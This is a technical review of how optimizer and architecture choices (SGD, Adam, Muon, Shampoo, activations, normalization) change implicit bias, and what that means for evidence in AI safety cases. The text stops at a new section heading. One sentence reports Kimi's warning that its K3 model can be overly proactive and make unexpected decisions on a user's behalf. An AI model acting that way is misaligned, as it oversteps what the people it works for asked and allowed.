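Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1), with label +1, and all weights start at zero. The negative gradient is always a positive multiple of x, so gradient descent keeps the weights in the direction (2, 1). Both entries of x are positive, so sign descent raises both weights equally, which keeps them in the direction (1, 1). Full-batch Adam does the same if the constant ε in its denominator is zero.

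| Direction of the weights | L2 margin | L∞ margin | Score for the new input (1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), gradient descent | 2.24 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| (1, 1), sign descent | 2.12 | 3 | −0.5 |

Each optimizer's classifier has the larger margin under that optimizer's own norm. Both classify the training example correctly but give the new input opposite labels, and longer training would never make the two classifiers the same. Their weight vectors are about 18 degrees apart, so they disagree on roughly a tenth of all input directions.

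A matrix of weights brings out what is special about Muon. Suppose the negative gradient is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

which has singular values 3 and 1. SGD moves the weights along G and keeps the 3 to 1 ratio, so the stronger pattern grows three times as fast. Muon sets both singular values to 1, and its update is the identity matrix. Sign descent replaces every entry with 1, which gives a matrix with singular values 2 and 0, so the weaker pattern gets no update at all. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, however, G has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and sign descent gives the same update as Muon. Its effect depends on which coordinates describe the weights, unlike the effect of SGD or Muon.

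### From linear classifiers to networks

These results carry over, in a weaker form, to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. The direction of the weights therefore still determines every prediction. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) established the link between norm and margin for steepest descent in such networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended this link to momentum, Adam and Muon.

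The result is weaker because many directions can satisfy the KKT conditions, which are the first-order conditions for a largest margin. The theorem guarantees that the limit is one of these directions, but not that it has the largest margin overall. Two runs of the same optimizer could therefore end at different solutions that are both consistent with the theorem.

Developers who use Muon often apply it only to weight matrices and train the remaining parameters with Adam. Gronich and Vardi proved that this combination has a margin of its own, under the norm

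$$\lVert\theta\rVert=\max\left\{\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_M}\,\lVert W\rVert_{\text{spectral}},\ \lVert u\rVert_\infty\right\}$$

where W stands for the matrices (the largest spectral norm among them counts), u for the other parameters, and η_A and η_M for the base step sizes of Adam and Muon. If Muon's step size is ten times Adam's, the matrices count for only a tenth of their size. Changing the ratio of the two step sizes therefore changes the bias, even though both optimizers stay the same. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, Gronich and Vardi found that each optimizer reached the largest margin under its predicted norm.

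### Why the optimizer's name is too coarse a condition

The table gives the limiting direction of a linear classifier's weights on separable data. This limit can also change with the batch size, the momentum and small constants in the code.

| Version of the optimizer | Direction in the limit |
|---|---|
| SGD, any batch size | Largest L2 margin |
| Adam, full batch, no stability constant | Largest L∞ margin |
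| Adam, full batch, small stability constant | Near the largest L∞ margin at first, the largest L2 margin much later |
| Adam, one example at a time | Depends on the data |
| Sign descent with momentum near 1, any batch size | Close to the largest L∞ margin |
| Muon, exact | Largest spectral-norm margin |
| Muon, as usually implemented | Largest Frobenius margin |

The batch-size result for Adam comes from *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025). When Adam processes one example at a time, its denominator accumulates the squared gradients of separate examples rather than the square of their average. Opposite-sign gradients for the same weight cancel in the numerator but not in the denominator, so weights no longer move by equal amounts.

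Baek and colleagues constructed a dataset on which per-sample Adam approaches the largest L2 margin, as gradient descent would, instead of the largest L∞ margin. The inputs are (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). All the entries within each input have the same absolute value, so Adam's denominator is the same for every weight and no longer evens out the steps. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, per-sample Adam approached neither the L2 nor the L∞ solution, and on a third dataset it approached the L∞ solution. Their description of the limit for general data assumes a batch size of 1 and a very long memory for squared gradients, so it doesn't show what happens at the batch sizes developers use.

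The behavior of other optimizers also depends on how training splits the data into batches. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, give an example with two training points in which sign descent without momentum, processing one point at a time, never classifies both correctly. Updates from the two points move the weights in opposite directions along the same line, and no weights on that line classify both points correctly. Batch size also affects Muon, which evens out the gradient's singular values. For a linear classifier, the gradient from a single example has only one nonzero singular value, so Muon without momentum at batch size 1 is the same as SGD with normalized steps.

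Momentum can restore the full-batch result approximately, because it averages over recent batches. The guarantee from Li and colleagues requires

$$\gamma>2(1-\beta)\,m(m^2-1)R$$

where γ is the largest possible margin, β the momentum, m the number of batches in one pass over the data, and R a bound on the size of the inputs. Since γ can't exceed 2R, a momentum of 0.95 satisfies this condition with at most two batches per pass. Pretraining uses many thousands. The condition is probably much stricter than necessary, as a momentum of 0.99 worked well with ten batches in one of their experiments, which is also outside the guarantee. Li and colleagues also proved that a correction for batch noise, which requires computing the full gradient once per pass, restores the full-batch limit at any batch size.

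Adam's stability constant, ε, prevents division by zero and is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε. Adam then divides every coordinate by nearly the same number, which makes it gradient descent with a different step size. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes for full-batch Adam. If the step size falls as one over the square root of the step count, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε)², which is about 340 for ε = 10⁻⁸. But by then the weights are already large and close to the L∞ solution, and turning them towards the L2 solution takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. They leave the exact power open, but if it were 2, the turn would take on the order of 10¹⁶ steps.

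So a theorem about the limit can be true of Adam and still give the wrong prediction for any feasible run. Fan and Szepesvári also found that the late change can improve or worsen performance on new data, depending on the data, even though the classifier fitted every training example long before.

Muon's usual code has a similar constant, 10⁻⁷. It also only approximates the step that sets all singular values to 1, by applying a polynomial to the matrix five times (Newton–Schulz iteration). *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that with any fixed number of iterations and a positive constant, Muon eventually approaches the solution with the largest Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does. This again happens because the constant dominates once the gradient is tiny.

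Removing the constant doesn't bring back the spectral-norm solution. For a single example with singular values 2 and 1, the five-step version settles on a weight for the stronger pattern that is between 5/9 and 3/4 of the weight for the weaker one. Wu and colleagues recovered the spectral-norm result by using a different polynomial and letting the number of iterations grow slowly during training.

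Their main theorem probably has little direct bearing on pretraining. With the default constants, the approximation becomes proportional to the gradient only when the gradient's norm is well below 10⁻⁹. For logistic loss and inputs of norm 1, the proof also requires a step size below about 10⁻⁹. The result matters more as a warning about evidence. Two implementations of "Muon" can have different limits because of a constant that few people would think to record.

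### Low-rank solutions and a hidden symmetry

Margin theorems concern classifiers, but optimizers also differ on problems where the model must fill in missing information. In a factored model, training adjusts two matrices U and V, and predictions depend only on their product, W = UVᵀ. When U and V start small, gradient descent tends to find a low-rank W, meaning one built from few independent patterns. This is a simplicity bias, with simplicity measured by rank. It arises because each pattern grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so the large ones fit the data before the small ones have grown much.

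Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, examined which optimizers keep this bias. Rotating both factors by the same matrix Q leaves the product unchanged:

$$(UQ)(VQ)^\top=UQQ^\top V^\top=UV^\top$$

Singh calls this the gauge symmetry. Two runs that start from rotated copies of the same factors make identical predictions at first, and gradient descent keeps their predictions identical. So do gradient descent with momentum, Muon (including its approximate version), Shampoo (another matrix-based optimizer) and "scalar-Adam", which uses one shared scale for all the weights instead of one per weight. Adam, RMSProp, sign descent, Lion and Adafactor do not, as they all apply a nonlinear operation to each coordinate separately. For example, sign descent turns a gradient of (5, 0) into (1, 0). In rotated coordinates the same gradient might be (3, 4), which sign descent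 turns into (1, 1). The first update, rotated the same way, would point along (3, 4) instead.

For an update that depends only on the current gradient G, the exact condition is that it has the form

$$\Delta=H(GG^\top)\,G$$

where H can be any matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. Rotation doesn't change GGᵀ, so it can't change H either. If the optimizer is steepest descent under some norm, it is enough to check that rotating a matrix from the right never changes its norm. The Frobenius and spectral norms pass this test and the L∞ norm fails it.

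Singh tested nine optimizers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from fewer than 500 measurements. With each optimizer at its best step size, every run of the four that respect the symmetry had a lower relative error (at most 0.313) than any run of the other five (at least 0.337).

Respecting the symmetry doesn't guarantee a low-rank solution. One optimizer that Singh designed respects it but did worse than Adam, as did Shampoo on most of the larger matrices. Sign descent with momentum, however, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank slowly enough. When Singh changed Adam just enough to restore the symmetry, its error fell from 0.570 to 0.461, compared with 0.201 for scalar-Adam. By this estimate, the broken symmetry accounts for about 30% of the difference between Adam and scalar-Adam. The rest comes from Adam's separate step sizes, which let weak patterns grow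 too early.

Muon preserves the symmetry but lets weak patterns grow faster than gradient descent does. It recovered exact rank-3 matrices better than gradient descent, but did worse once more than about 4% of the target's energy lay outside the three main patterns. Evidence that gradient descent finds low-rank solutions therefore doesn't automatically transfer to Muon.

One of Singh's theorems does let evidence carry over from one optimizer to another. If an optimizer only divides the whole gradient by a single changing number, in the limit of small steps it follows the same path as gradient descent at a different speed. Conclusions about the path or its end point therefore carry over, but conclusions about training time do not. The proof doesn't cover every detail of scalar-Adam, so Singh also compared it with gradient descent on satellite and aerial image data. At the smallest step size,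 their test error and effective rank agreed in all 16 pairs of runs. By contrast, the distance between Adam's solution and gradient descent's was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between the solutions of two gradient-descent runs with different step sizes, and smaller steps did not close the gap.

Language models contain the same symmetry. An attention head computes its scores from the product of its query and key weight matrices, and LoRA fine-tuning trains a product of two small matrices. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed exactly the same function, but with the query and key matrices of one rotated. Under Adam, the pair differed after the first step, and by the end their query–key products were 56% apart. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the pair continued to match up to rounding error. Adam therefore adds a form of path dependence, because its result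 depends on a detail of the starting weights that doesn't affect the starting model's behaviour.

### Which assumptions language-model training breaks

Separability is the first assumption to fail in pretraining. The margin theorems require a loss that can approach zero, but the same context in text often has several valid continuations. If "tea" follows a certain context twice as often as "coffee", the best possible model scores "tea" higher by log 2, about 0.69, and a larger gap would increase the loss. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) showed that gradient descent on a linear model matches such ratios among the tokens that occur, while the loss can fall only to the entropy of the data. Supervised fine-tuning may be closer to the theory when developers train repeatedly on a small dataset with one answer per prompt.

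Transformers aren't homogeneous, partly because of their normalization layers. Gronich and Vardi list non-homogeneous networks as an open problem for Adam and Muon. Their proof also requires smooth activation functions, or an extra condition that their experiments with ReLU networks appeared to violate. They also assume that the direction of the weights converges, which no one has proved for these optimizers.

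The margin theorems also assume that weights grow without limit, which weight decay, the shrinking step that sets AdamW apart from Adam, prevents. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) shows instead that if AdamW converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the KKT conditions for minimizing the loss under a limit on the L∞ norm. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) has a similar result for Muon, where the limit on the spectral norm is 1/λ for a weight-decay coefficient λ, so a coefficient of 0.1 caps the norm at 10. The norm still matches the optimizer, but these results are about minimizing a constrained loss, so a safety case can't cite them as evidence of a large margin.

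Most of these proofs also assume step sizes that shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. Real schedules stop after a fixed number of steps, when the weights can still be very far from the theoretical limit. For gradient descent, the gap to the largest margin shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the gap requires squaring t, for instance from 100,000 to 10 billion. Fan and colleagues proved faster rates for other optimizers. Four times as many steps halve the bound on the gap for sign and spectral descent, and eight times as many halve it for Adam. A low training loss does not show that the weights are near the limit, because for gradient descent the loss falls far faster than the margin improves.

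The description of a single update needs none of these assumptions. At every step, exact Muon gives equal weight to every pattern in its momentum matrix, for any data and architecture. A reviewer can therefore use gradients from the developer's own model to calculate how the old and new optimizers would change the weights. However, no current theorem predicts where a transformer's weights will end up after many such updates.

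## Changing the optimizer: what experiments on trained networks found

Several developers of large language models have switched from AdamW to Muon, so reviewers now have to account for this change. Experiments on smaller networks have found that changing the optimizer can alter which features a network relies on, how much it forgets and how large its internal values become. Most of these experiments used image classifiers or toy tasks. Comparisons of optimizers on large language models have mainly measured training loss and benchmark scores.

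### Large models trained with Muon

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes an early use of Muon to pretrain a model with about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. In the Kimi team's earlier tests, Muon had clearly outperformed AdamW with the same compute. For the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, Kimi (2026) used a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately. DeepSeek and the developers of Motif 3 have also adopted Muon, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describe a mixture of optimizers.

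| Model | What Muon trains | What other optimizers train |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Most of the network | AdamW: token embeddings, prediction head, normalization weights, some biases and gating factors |
| Motif 3 | Most weight matrices | AdamW: token embeddings, output layer, vector-shaped parameters |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Most weight matrices, with query and key weights split by head | AdamW: normalization weights, biases, scaling factors. A third method: token embeddings, prediction head, memory tables |

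Developers draw the line between Muon and the other optimizers in different places.

Before training its large model, the Kimi team found that attention scores grew very large more often with Muon than with AdamW. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest scores under plain Muon quickly passed 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. The team's remedy, QK-Clip, checks each head's largest score S after every update. If S is above 100, QK-Clip normally multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(100/S). For example, if S is 400, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, which lowers the score to 100. In Kimi K2's training run, the largest scores soon reached the cap of 100 and fell to a normal range only after about 30% of the steps.

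Evidence that attention scores stay moderate under AdamW does not carry over to plain Muon. Fixing this can mean changing the architecture as well as the optimizer. DeepSeek-V4, for example, normalizes the queries and keys before computing attention scores, so it doesn't need QK-Clip.

Developers also disagree about how to apply Muon to attention. A single query matrix holds the weights of many heads, so applying Muon to the whole matrix ties their updates together. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, splitting the matrix by head worked better for DeepSeek, and the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 developers found the same. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) reports that, in a small GPT-2 model, the split version learned faster early on but the whole-matrix version did better later. A short test could therefore favour the version that does worse in longer training.

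### Which features the network relies on

A spurious feature predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A network that relies on one has learned a shortcut. People who make simplicity arguments about AI safety often predict this kind of failure. Researchers had repeatedly found that SGD favours simple features, including spurious ones. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Adam does the same.

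The first problem was simple enough to analyse mathematically. Points of one class form a cluster on the left of a plane, and points of the other class form two clusters, at the upper right and lower right. The best boundary between the classes is bent. For a simplified two-layer network with unlimited data, gradient descent provably learns a straight boundary that uses only the horizontal coordinate. Sign descent, which stands in for Adam without momentum, learns a bent boundary because even a small vertical gradient produces a full-sized step.

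With 5,000 training points and comparable training loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher. The differences were much larger on tasks deliberately designed to contain a shortcut.

| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch: accuracy after swapping the colours | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above a photo of a vehicle: accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
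| The same, after retraining only the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Yes/no inputs: correlation with the intended rule | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Yes/no inputs: correlation with the shortcut | 0.78 | 0.36 |

In the vehicle task, the photo always determined the right answer, while the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Both optimizers produced networks that mostly failed when the photo and digit disagreed, so Adam resisted the shortcut only in comparison with SGD. With its last layer retrained, the SGD-trained network reached 71% accuracy, which means it had learned a good deal about vehicles that its original output made little use of. For the yes/no task, the researchers also retrained the last layer before measuring the correlations. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on four public datasets, two of them text.

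Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that replacing SGD with Adam or Muon can make a network either more or less prone to relying on shortcuts. They added a single bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a different position for each digit, so a network could classify the training images by the digit's shape or by the pixel. They trained a small image classifier with SGD, Adam and Muon, using the best learning rate they found for each.

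At the standard brightness, the SGD-trained network relied more on the digit's shape and did better than the other two on images without the pixel. On images where the pixel pointed to the wrong digit, it followed the shape more often, while the Muon-trained network followed the pixel more often. With a brighter pixel, the ranking reversed and the Muon-trained network did better than the SGD-trained one.

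The theory of linear networks suggests why. Gradient descent starting from small weights learns strong patterns first, taking time proportional to 1/s to learn a pattern of strength s. A simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed and finishes each in time proportional to √s. For patterns of strength 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, while the simplified Muon takes half as long. Learning strong patterns first helps when the intended feature is stronger than the shortcut and hurts when it is weaker.

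The claim that SGD prefers simple features therefore needs restating before anyone applies it to another optimizer. A version that fits both studies is that SGD first learns whichever feature has the strongest signal in the data, while Adam and Muon learn strong and weak features more evenly. To use this in a safety case, a developer would need to know whether the intended behaviour or the shortcut gives the stronger signal. Signal strength is easy to adjust when the feature is a pixel, but nobody has an established way to measure it for being honest and for only appearing honest.

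Dragutinović and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the networks' last hidden layer and found that both features were present throughout training under both SGD and Muon. In this experiment, the optimizer changed how much weight the network gave each feature. A check that only tests whether a model represents the intended concept could therefore pass both before and after a change of optimizer that altered the model's behaviour.

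*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Muon. It compares Muon with Adam, whereas Dragutinović and colleagues mainly compared Muon with SGD, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The comparison with Adam is more relevant for language models.

### Applying one rule to new combinations

Learning several patterns at once can also affect whether a network finds a rule that its training examples share. Dragutinović and colleagues built a network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all connected through one hidden layer. The task was to turn each of four numbers into a fixed vector. They trained the network on 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output and tested it on the other 35.

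The networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both fitted the training combinations perfectly, but only the SGD-trained network also gave the right answers for the untrained combinations. A solution that many combinations share receives gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than separate solutions for each combination. The simplified Muon evens out the update, which removes that advantage.

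The researchers then trained a two-layer transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested it on steps of −2. With SGD, it did nearly as well on −2 as on 2. With Muon, Adam or AdamW, it failed to learn the −2 step. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, or added LayerNorm or feed-forward layers. Language models usually have all three, or close equivalents, so this experiment is weak evidence that SGD would generalize better than Muon in a language model. It also gives no reason to prefer AdamW to Muon, because both failed to learn the −2 step.

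### Forgetting earlier training

Developers train language models in stages, so it matters how much a model retains from one stage after the next. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimizer also affects this. They trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately, started all three from the same weights in each of ten trials, and ended training on each task when its test error stopped improving. After the third task, the Shampoo-trained networks had the best average accuracy across all three because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones.

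In a second experiment, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, for one pass each. With Adam, it was accurate at the end only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not close the gap.

The researchers' explanation is that Shampoo accounts for how changes to different weights interact, so its updates disturb fewer directions that earlier tasks depend on. Consistent with this, the Shampoo-trained network's activations had a lower effective rank, meaning they varied along fewer independent directions. If language models behaved the same way, a tendency instilled early, safe or dangerous, would last longer under a Shampoo-like optimizer. The experiments used very small networks and digit images, so they are only a reason to test this in language models.

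The result on rank also doesn't extend easily to Muon. Without its running averages, Shampoo makes the same update as exact Muon without momentum. Yet Dragutinović and colleagues found that this update gave the hidden layer a higher effective rank than SGD did. Both results can be correct, because Dragutinović and colleagues measured the rank of a weight matrix, while Pascanu and colleagues measured the rank of the activations, on different tasks.

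### Models with equal error that compute different functions

Developers often judge a new optimizer by whether the model reaches the same error as before. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) tested how many differences between models this comparison can miss. They trained networks to forecast the daily volatility of S&P 500 shares (how much their prices move). They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each of the 12 combinations, and trained each 13 times. On 564,795 test observations, 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations had statistically indistinguishable average errors.

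They then compared the models' predictions. In their most tightly controlled test, models trained with different optimizers started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, switching optimizers changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning training with the same optimizer did. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the models' error sizes differed by less than 0.7% of it.

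The networks also used past observations differently. In one recurrent architecture, networks trained with Muon gave more weight to the middle of the input period, while those trained with Adam gave more weight to the most recent observations. Among share portfolios based on the networks' forecasts, some required much more trading than others for a similar return relative to risk.

The only exception among the 12 comparisons was Adam against Muon on a transformer, where changing the optimizer made no more difference than rerunning training. This comparison is the closest to what language-model developers are doing, so the result is mildly reassuring. But the transformer was small, the task was very noisy, and the researchers measured an average distance over ordinary test data, which reveals little about rare inputs.

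### Outlier activations

Some safety arguments rely on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal values represent. In a transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. Nothing in the basic mathematics of the architecture makes one position in this list more important than another, but a few positions often have far larger values than the rest, called outlier activations.

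Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out layer normalization and rounding error as the cause. They provisionally blamed Adam, which scales each weight's update separately and so treats individual coordinates as special. Singh's later rotation experiments fit this explanation.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used the Muon optimizer to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Excess kurtosis, a measure of outliers that is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few values are extreme, was 0.04 in their model and 1,818.56 in a standard one. They also simplified the normalization layers and added a learned transformation to the embeddings, so the whole difference can't be attributed to Muon.

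An interpretability method that depends on outliers or on particular coordinates could therefore stop working after a change of optimizer. But the published Muon models may keep their outliers, because Motif 3 and DeepSeek-V4 still use AdamW for the embeddings, which write directly into the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced AdamW there with a rule that equalizes update size across the columns of the embedding table, each of which corresponds to one coordinate. Like AdamW, this rule depends on the choice of coordinates, so replacing AdamW may not be enough to remove the outliers.

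### A result about sharpness that survived in a new form

Sharpness is the loss's curvature in its most curved direction. Many researchers have linked low sharpness to good generalization, so a safety argument might cite evidence that training avoids sharp solutions. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) found that under full-batch gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near that value.

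The number comes from a simple calculation. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by

$$1-\eta\lambda$$

If λ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum than it started. With a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200. In a real network, the overshooting pushes the weights towards less curved regions, which keeps the sharpness close to the threshold.

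In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), Cohen and colleagues found that this does not hold for Adam in its original form. Under full-batch Adam, a different quantity settles, the preconditioned sharpness. This is the curvature after taking into account that Adam uses a different step size for each weight. The threshold also changes, because Adam averages gradients over time:

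$$\frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta}$$

Here β₁ controls the length of the average, and its usual value of 0.9 gives 38/η. Training with smaller batches has a similar effect, which becomes clearer as the batch size grows.

Training with both optimizers tends to settle at the edge of its own stability, so the general result holds. But a safety argument would more likely rely on the conclusion that training stays away from sharp regions, and that conclusion does not carry over to Adam. Cohen and colleagues found that Adam can keep moving into regions of higher ordinary sharpness because it adjusts its step sizes to compensate. A reviewer who only replaced 2/η with 38/η would still be wrongly applying the threshold to ordinary sharpness.

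### Tuning and unequal loss

The main objection to optimizer comparisons is that the measured differences may come mostly from tuning one optimizer better than another, or from stopping the runs at different losses, rather than from the optimizers themselves.

Tuning can change the loss enough that a careless researcher could mistake its effect for the optimizer's. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested Muon on a language model with 130 million parameters, changing one setting at a time. The baseline loss was 3.464. A lower learning rate raised it to 3.491, and letting the learning rate fall during only the last fifth of training raised it to 3.516. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) addresses this problem by matching data, training time and tuning budget in its comparisons.

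Among the studies of learned functions, Cortesi and colleagues' study has the best controls. They tuned each optimizer separately, compared networks with nearly equal error, repeated their runs and, in one test, used identical starting weights and data order. Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately in their first experiment and used the same starting weights. Dragutinović and colleagues tuned the learning rates in their pixel experiment, and both optimizers fitted the training data perfectly in their task with seven inputs and outputs. Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam at similar training loss for the clusters of points and the yes/no inputs.

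Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, examined the problem of unequal loss directly. They used an update rule with an adjustable exponent p:

$$\Delta\theta_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{(v_i+\epsilon)^p}$$

For each weight, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of the squared gradient. When p is 0, the rule is close to SGD with momentum, and when p is 1/2 it is close to Adam. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another of 0.01. The first moves 100 times as far as the second at p = 0, 10 times as far at p = 1/4, and the same distance at p = 1/2. Changing the learning rate scales both steps equally, so their ratio stays the same.

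When Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same training loss, most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared, but the effect of p remained. Unequal training progress can therefore explain some apparent differences between training methods, but probably not all. Part of the effect of p follows from the formula, though, because the researchers measured how updates were divided among the weights, which p directly changes. Their image-classification results are more relevant to behaviour. A larger p reduced the loss on most images but could increase it on the hardest ones. It also changed which images were hardest, and an average would hide such changes.

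Even a well-controlled comparison of optimizers may not show a reviewer whether old evidence holds for a new training recipe as a whole. Researchers hold other settings fixed to isolate the optimizer's effect, but a developer who adopts Muon usually changes the learning rate too, and perhaps the batch size and attention layers. The developer should therefore compare the two complete recipes, and can use the controlled experiments to decide which differences to look for.

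### What researchers have tested on language models

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports some of the largest published comparisons of Muon and AdamW, using a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Muon matched or outperformed AdamW on both, with the largest gains in coding and commonsense reasoning. Muon also continued to improve as batch size increased, while AdamW did not. Developers who switch to Muon therefore have a reason to use larger batches too, which can separately change the inductive bias.

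These tests establish that Muon works well at scale, but they compare only the models' performance. Dragutinović and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu, Wang and Zhang in which a GPT-2 model memorized more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD. Liu and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning causes less forgetting when it uses the same optimizer as pretraining. Switching optimizers for only one of the two stages could therefore change how much of the pretrained model's behaviour survives.

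None of these comparisons measured deception, reward-seeking or willingness to accept correction. The nearest evidence concerns shortcuts, memorization and forgetting, mostly in small networks. Kimi warns that Kimi K3, which was trained with Muon, can be excessively proactive and may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. It attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. Without an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW, nobody can tell whether the optimizer contributed.

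## Changing the architecture, normalization or activation function

Changing the network can change the inductive bias even when the optimizer stays the same. Some of the parts that matter most look like minor details, such as the activation function (the simple nonlinear function a network applies between layers), the connections that skip over layers, and the normalization layers. Researchers have measured the individual effects of several of these parts, mostly in small networks.

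### Scoring networks before any training

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied networks with random weights, so that no optimizer could contribute to the bias. They fed each network a regular grid of inputs between −1 and 1 and recorded the output at every point. For a network with two inputs, this gives a greyscale picture of the function.

They scored each function's complexity in three ways. The first rewrites the picture as a sum of waves and takes their average frequency, weighted by strength:

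$$C(f)=\frac{\sum_k \tilde f(k)\,k}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

Here f̃(k) is the strength of the waves with frequency k. A function with strength 8 at frequency 1 and strength 2 at frequency 10 scores 2.8, and one with strength 5 at both scores 5.5. The second measure does the same with polynomials of increasing order, and the third is how poorly the list of outputs compresses. The three scores were closely correlated.

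| Component | Complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at any depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (smoother relatives of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Close to the lowest, with every activation |
| Layer normalization | No longer depends on weight size |
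| Multiplying internal values together, as attention and gating do | Higher, even with ReLU |
| Greater width | No change |

ReLU is unusual because multiplying a network's weights and biases by a positive constant only rescales the function it computes. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so larger weights turn gentle slopes into sharp steps. The result for width fits Peleg and Hein's finding that wider networks generalized better under SGD but not under guess and check.

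Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, by giving it sine waves of fixed frequencies to combine. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice. When they repeated Chiang and colleagues' random search with this network, the search no longer found solutions that generalized. So random search depends on a bias that only some network designs have.

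The same components matter in transformers. Teney and colleagues initialized GPT-2 with random weights 1,000 times, had each untrained model generate 100 tokens, and measured how well the sequences compressed. The standard model produced fairly simple sequences. Replacing its GELU activations with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. Attention increases a transformer's complexity, while normalization and residual connections reduce it, so changing one component can change the net effect. Many newer language models have gated feed-forward layers, which GPT-2 lacks, so its results may not apply to them.

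### From random networks to trained ones

To test whether the differences in scores persist after training, Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up a list of whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by M was at most M/2. With a smaller M, the answer flips more often as the sum grows, so the function is more complex. A ReLU network solved the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it could fit the training data perfectly and still failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies the activation's input. The harder versions needed a larger constant, which also makes random networks more complex.

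In another task, a network could predict the label from a handwritten digit or from the colour of a band beside it. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour. Networks relied on the digit most at a medium level of complexity and less at higher levels.

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) also applied the Fourier score to reinforcement learning, using networks trained to control simulated humanoids and dogs. Residual connections and layer normalization again made random networks simpler, and simpler designs earned more reward. Adding residual connections to a plain network raised the average return by 50 points, adding layer normalization raised it by 150, and using all of SimBa's components raised it by 550. These components also keep a network's internal values stable during training, so simplicity may not fully explain the gain.

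### Tasks where the usual bias hurts

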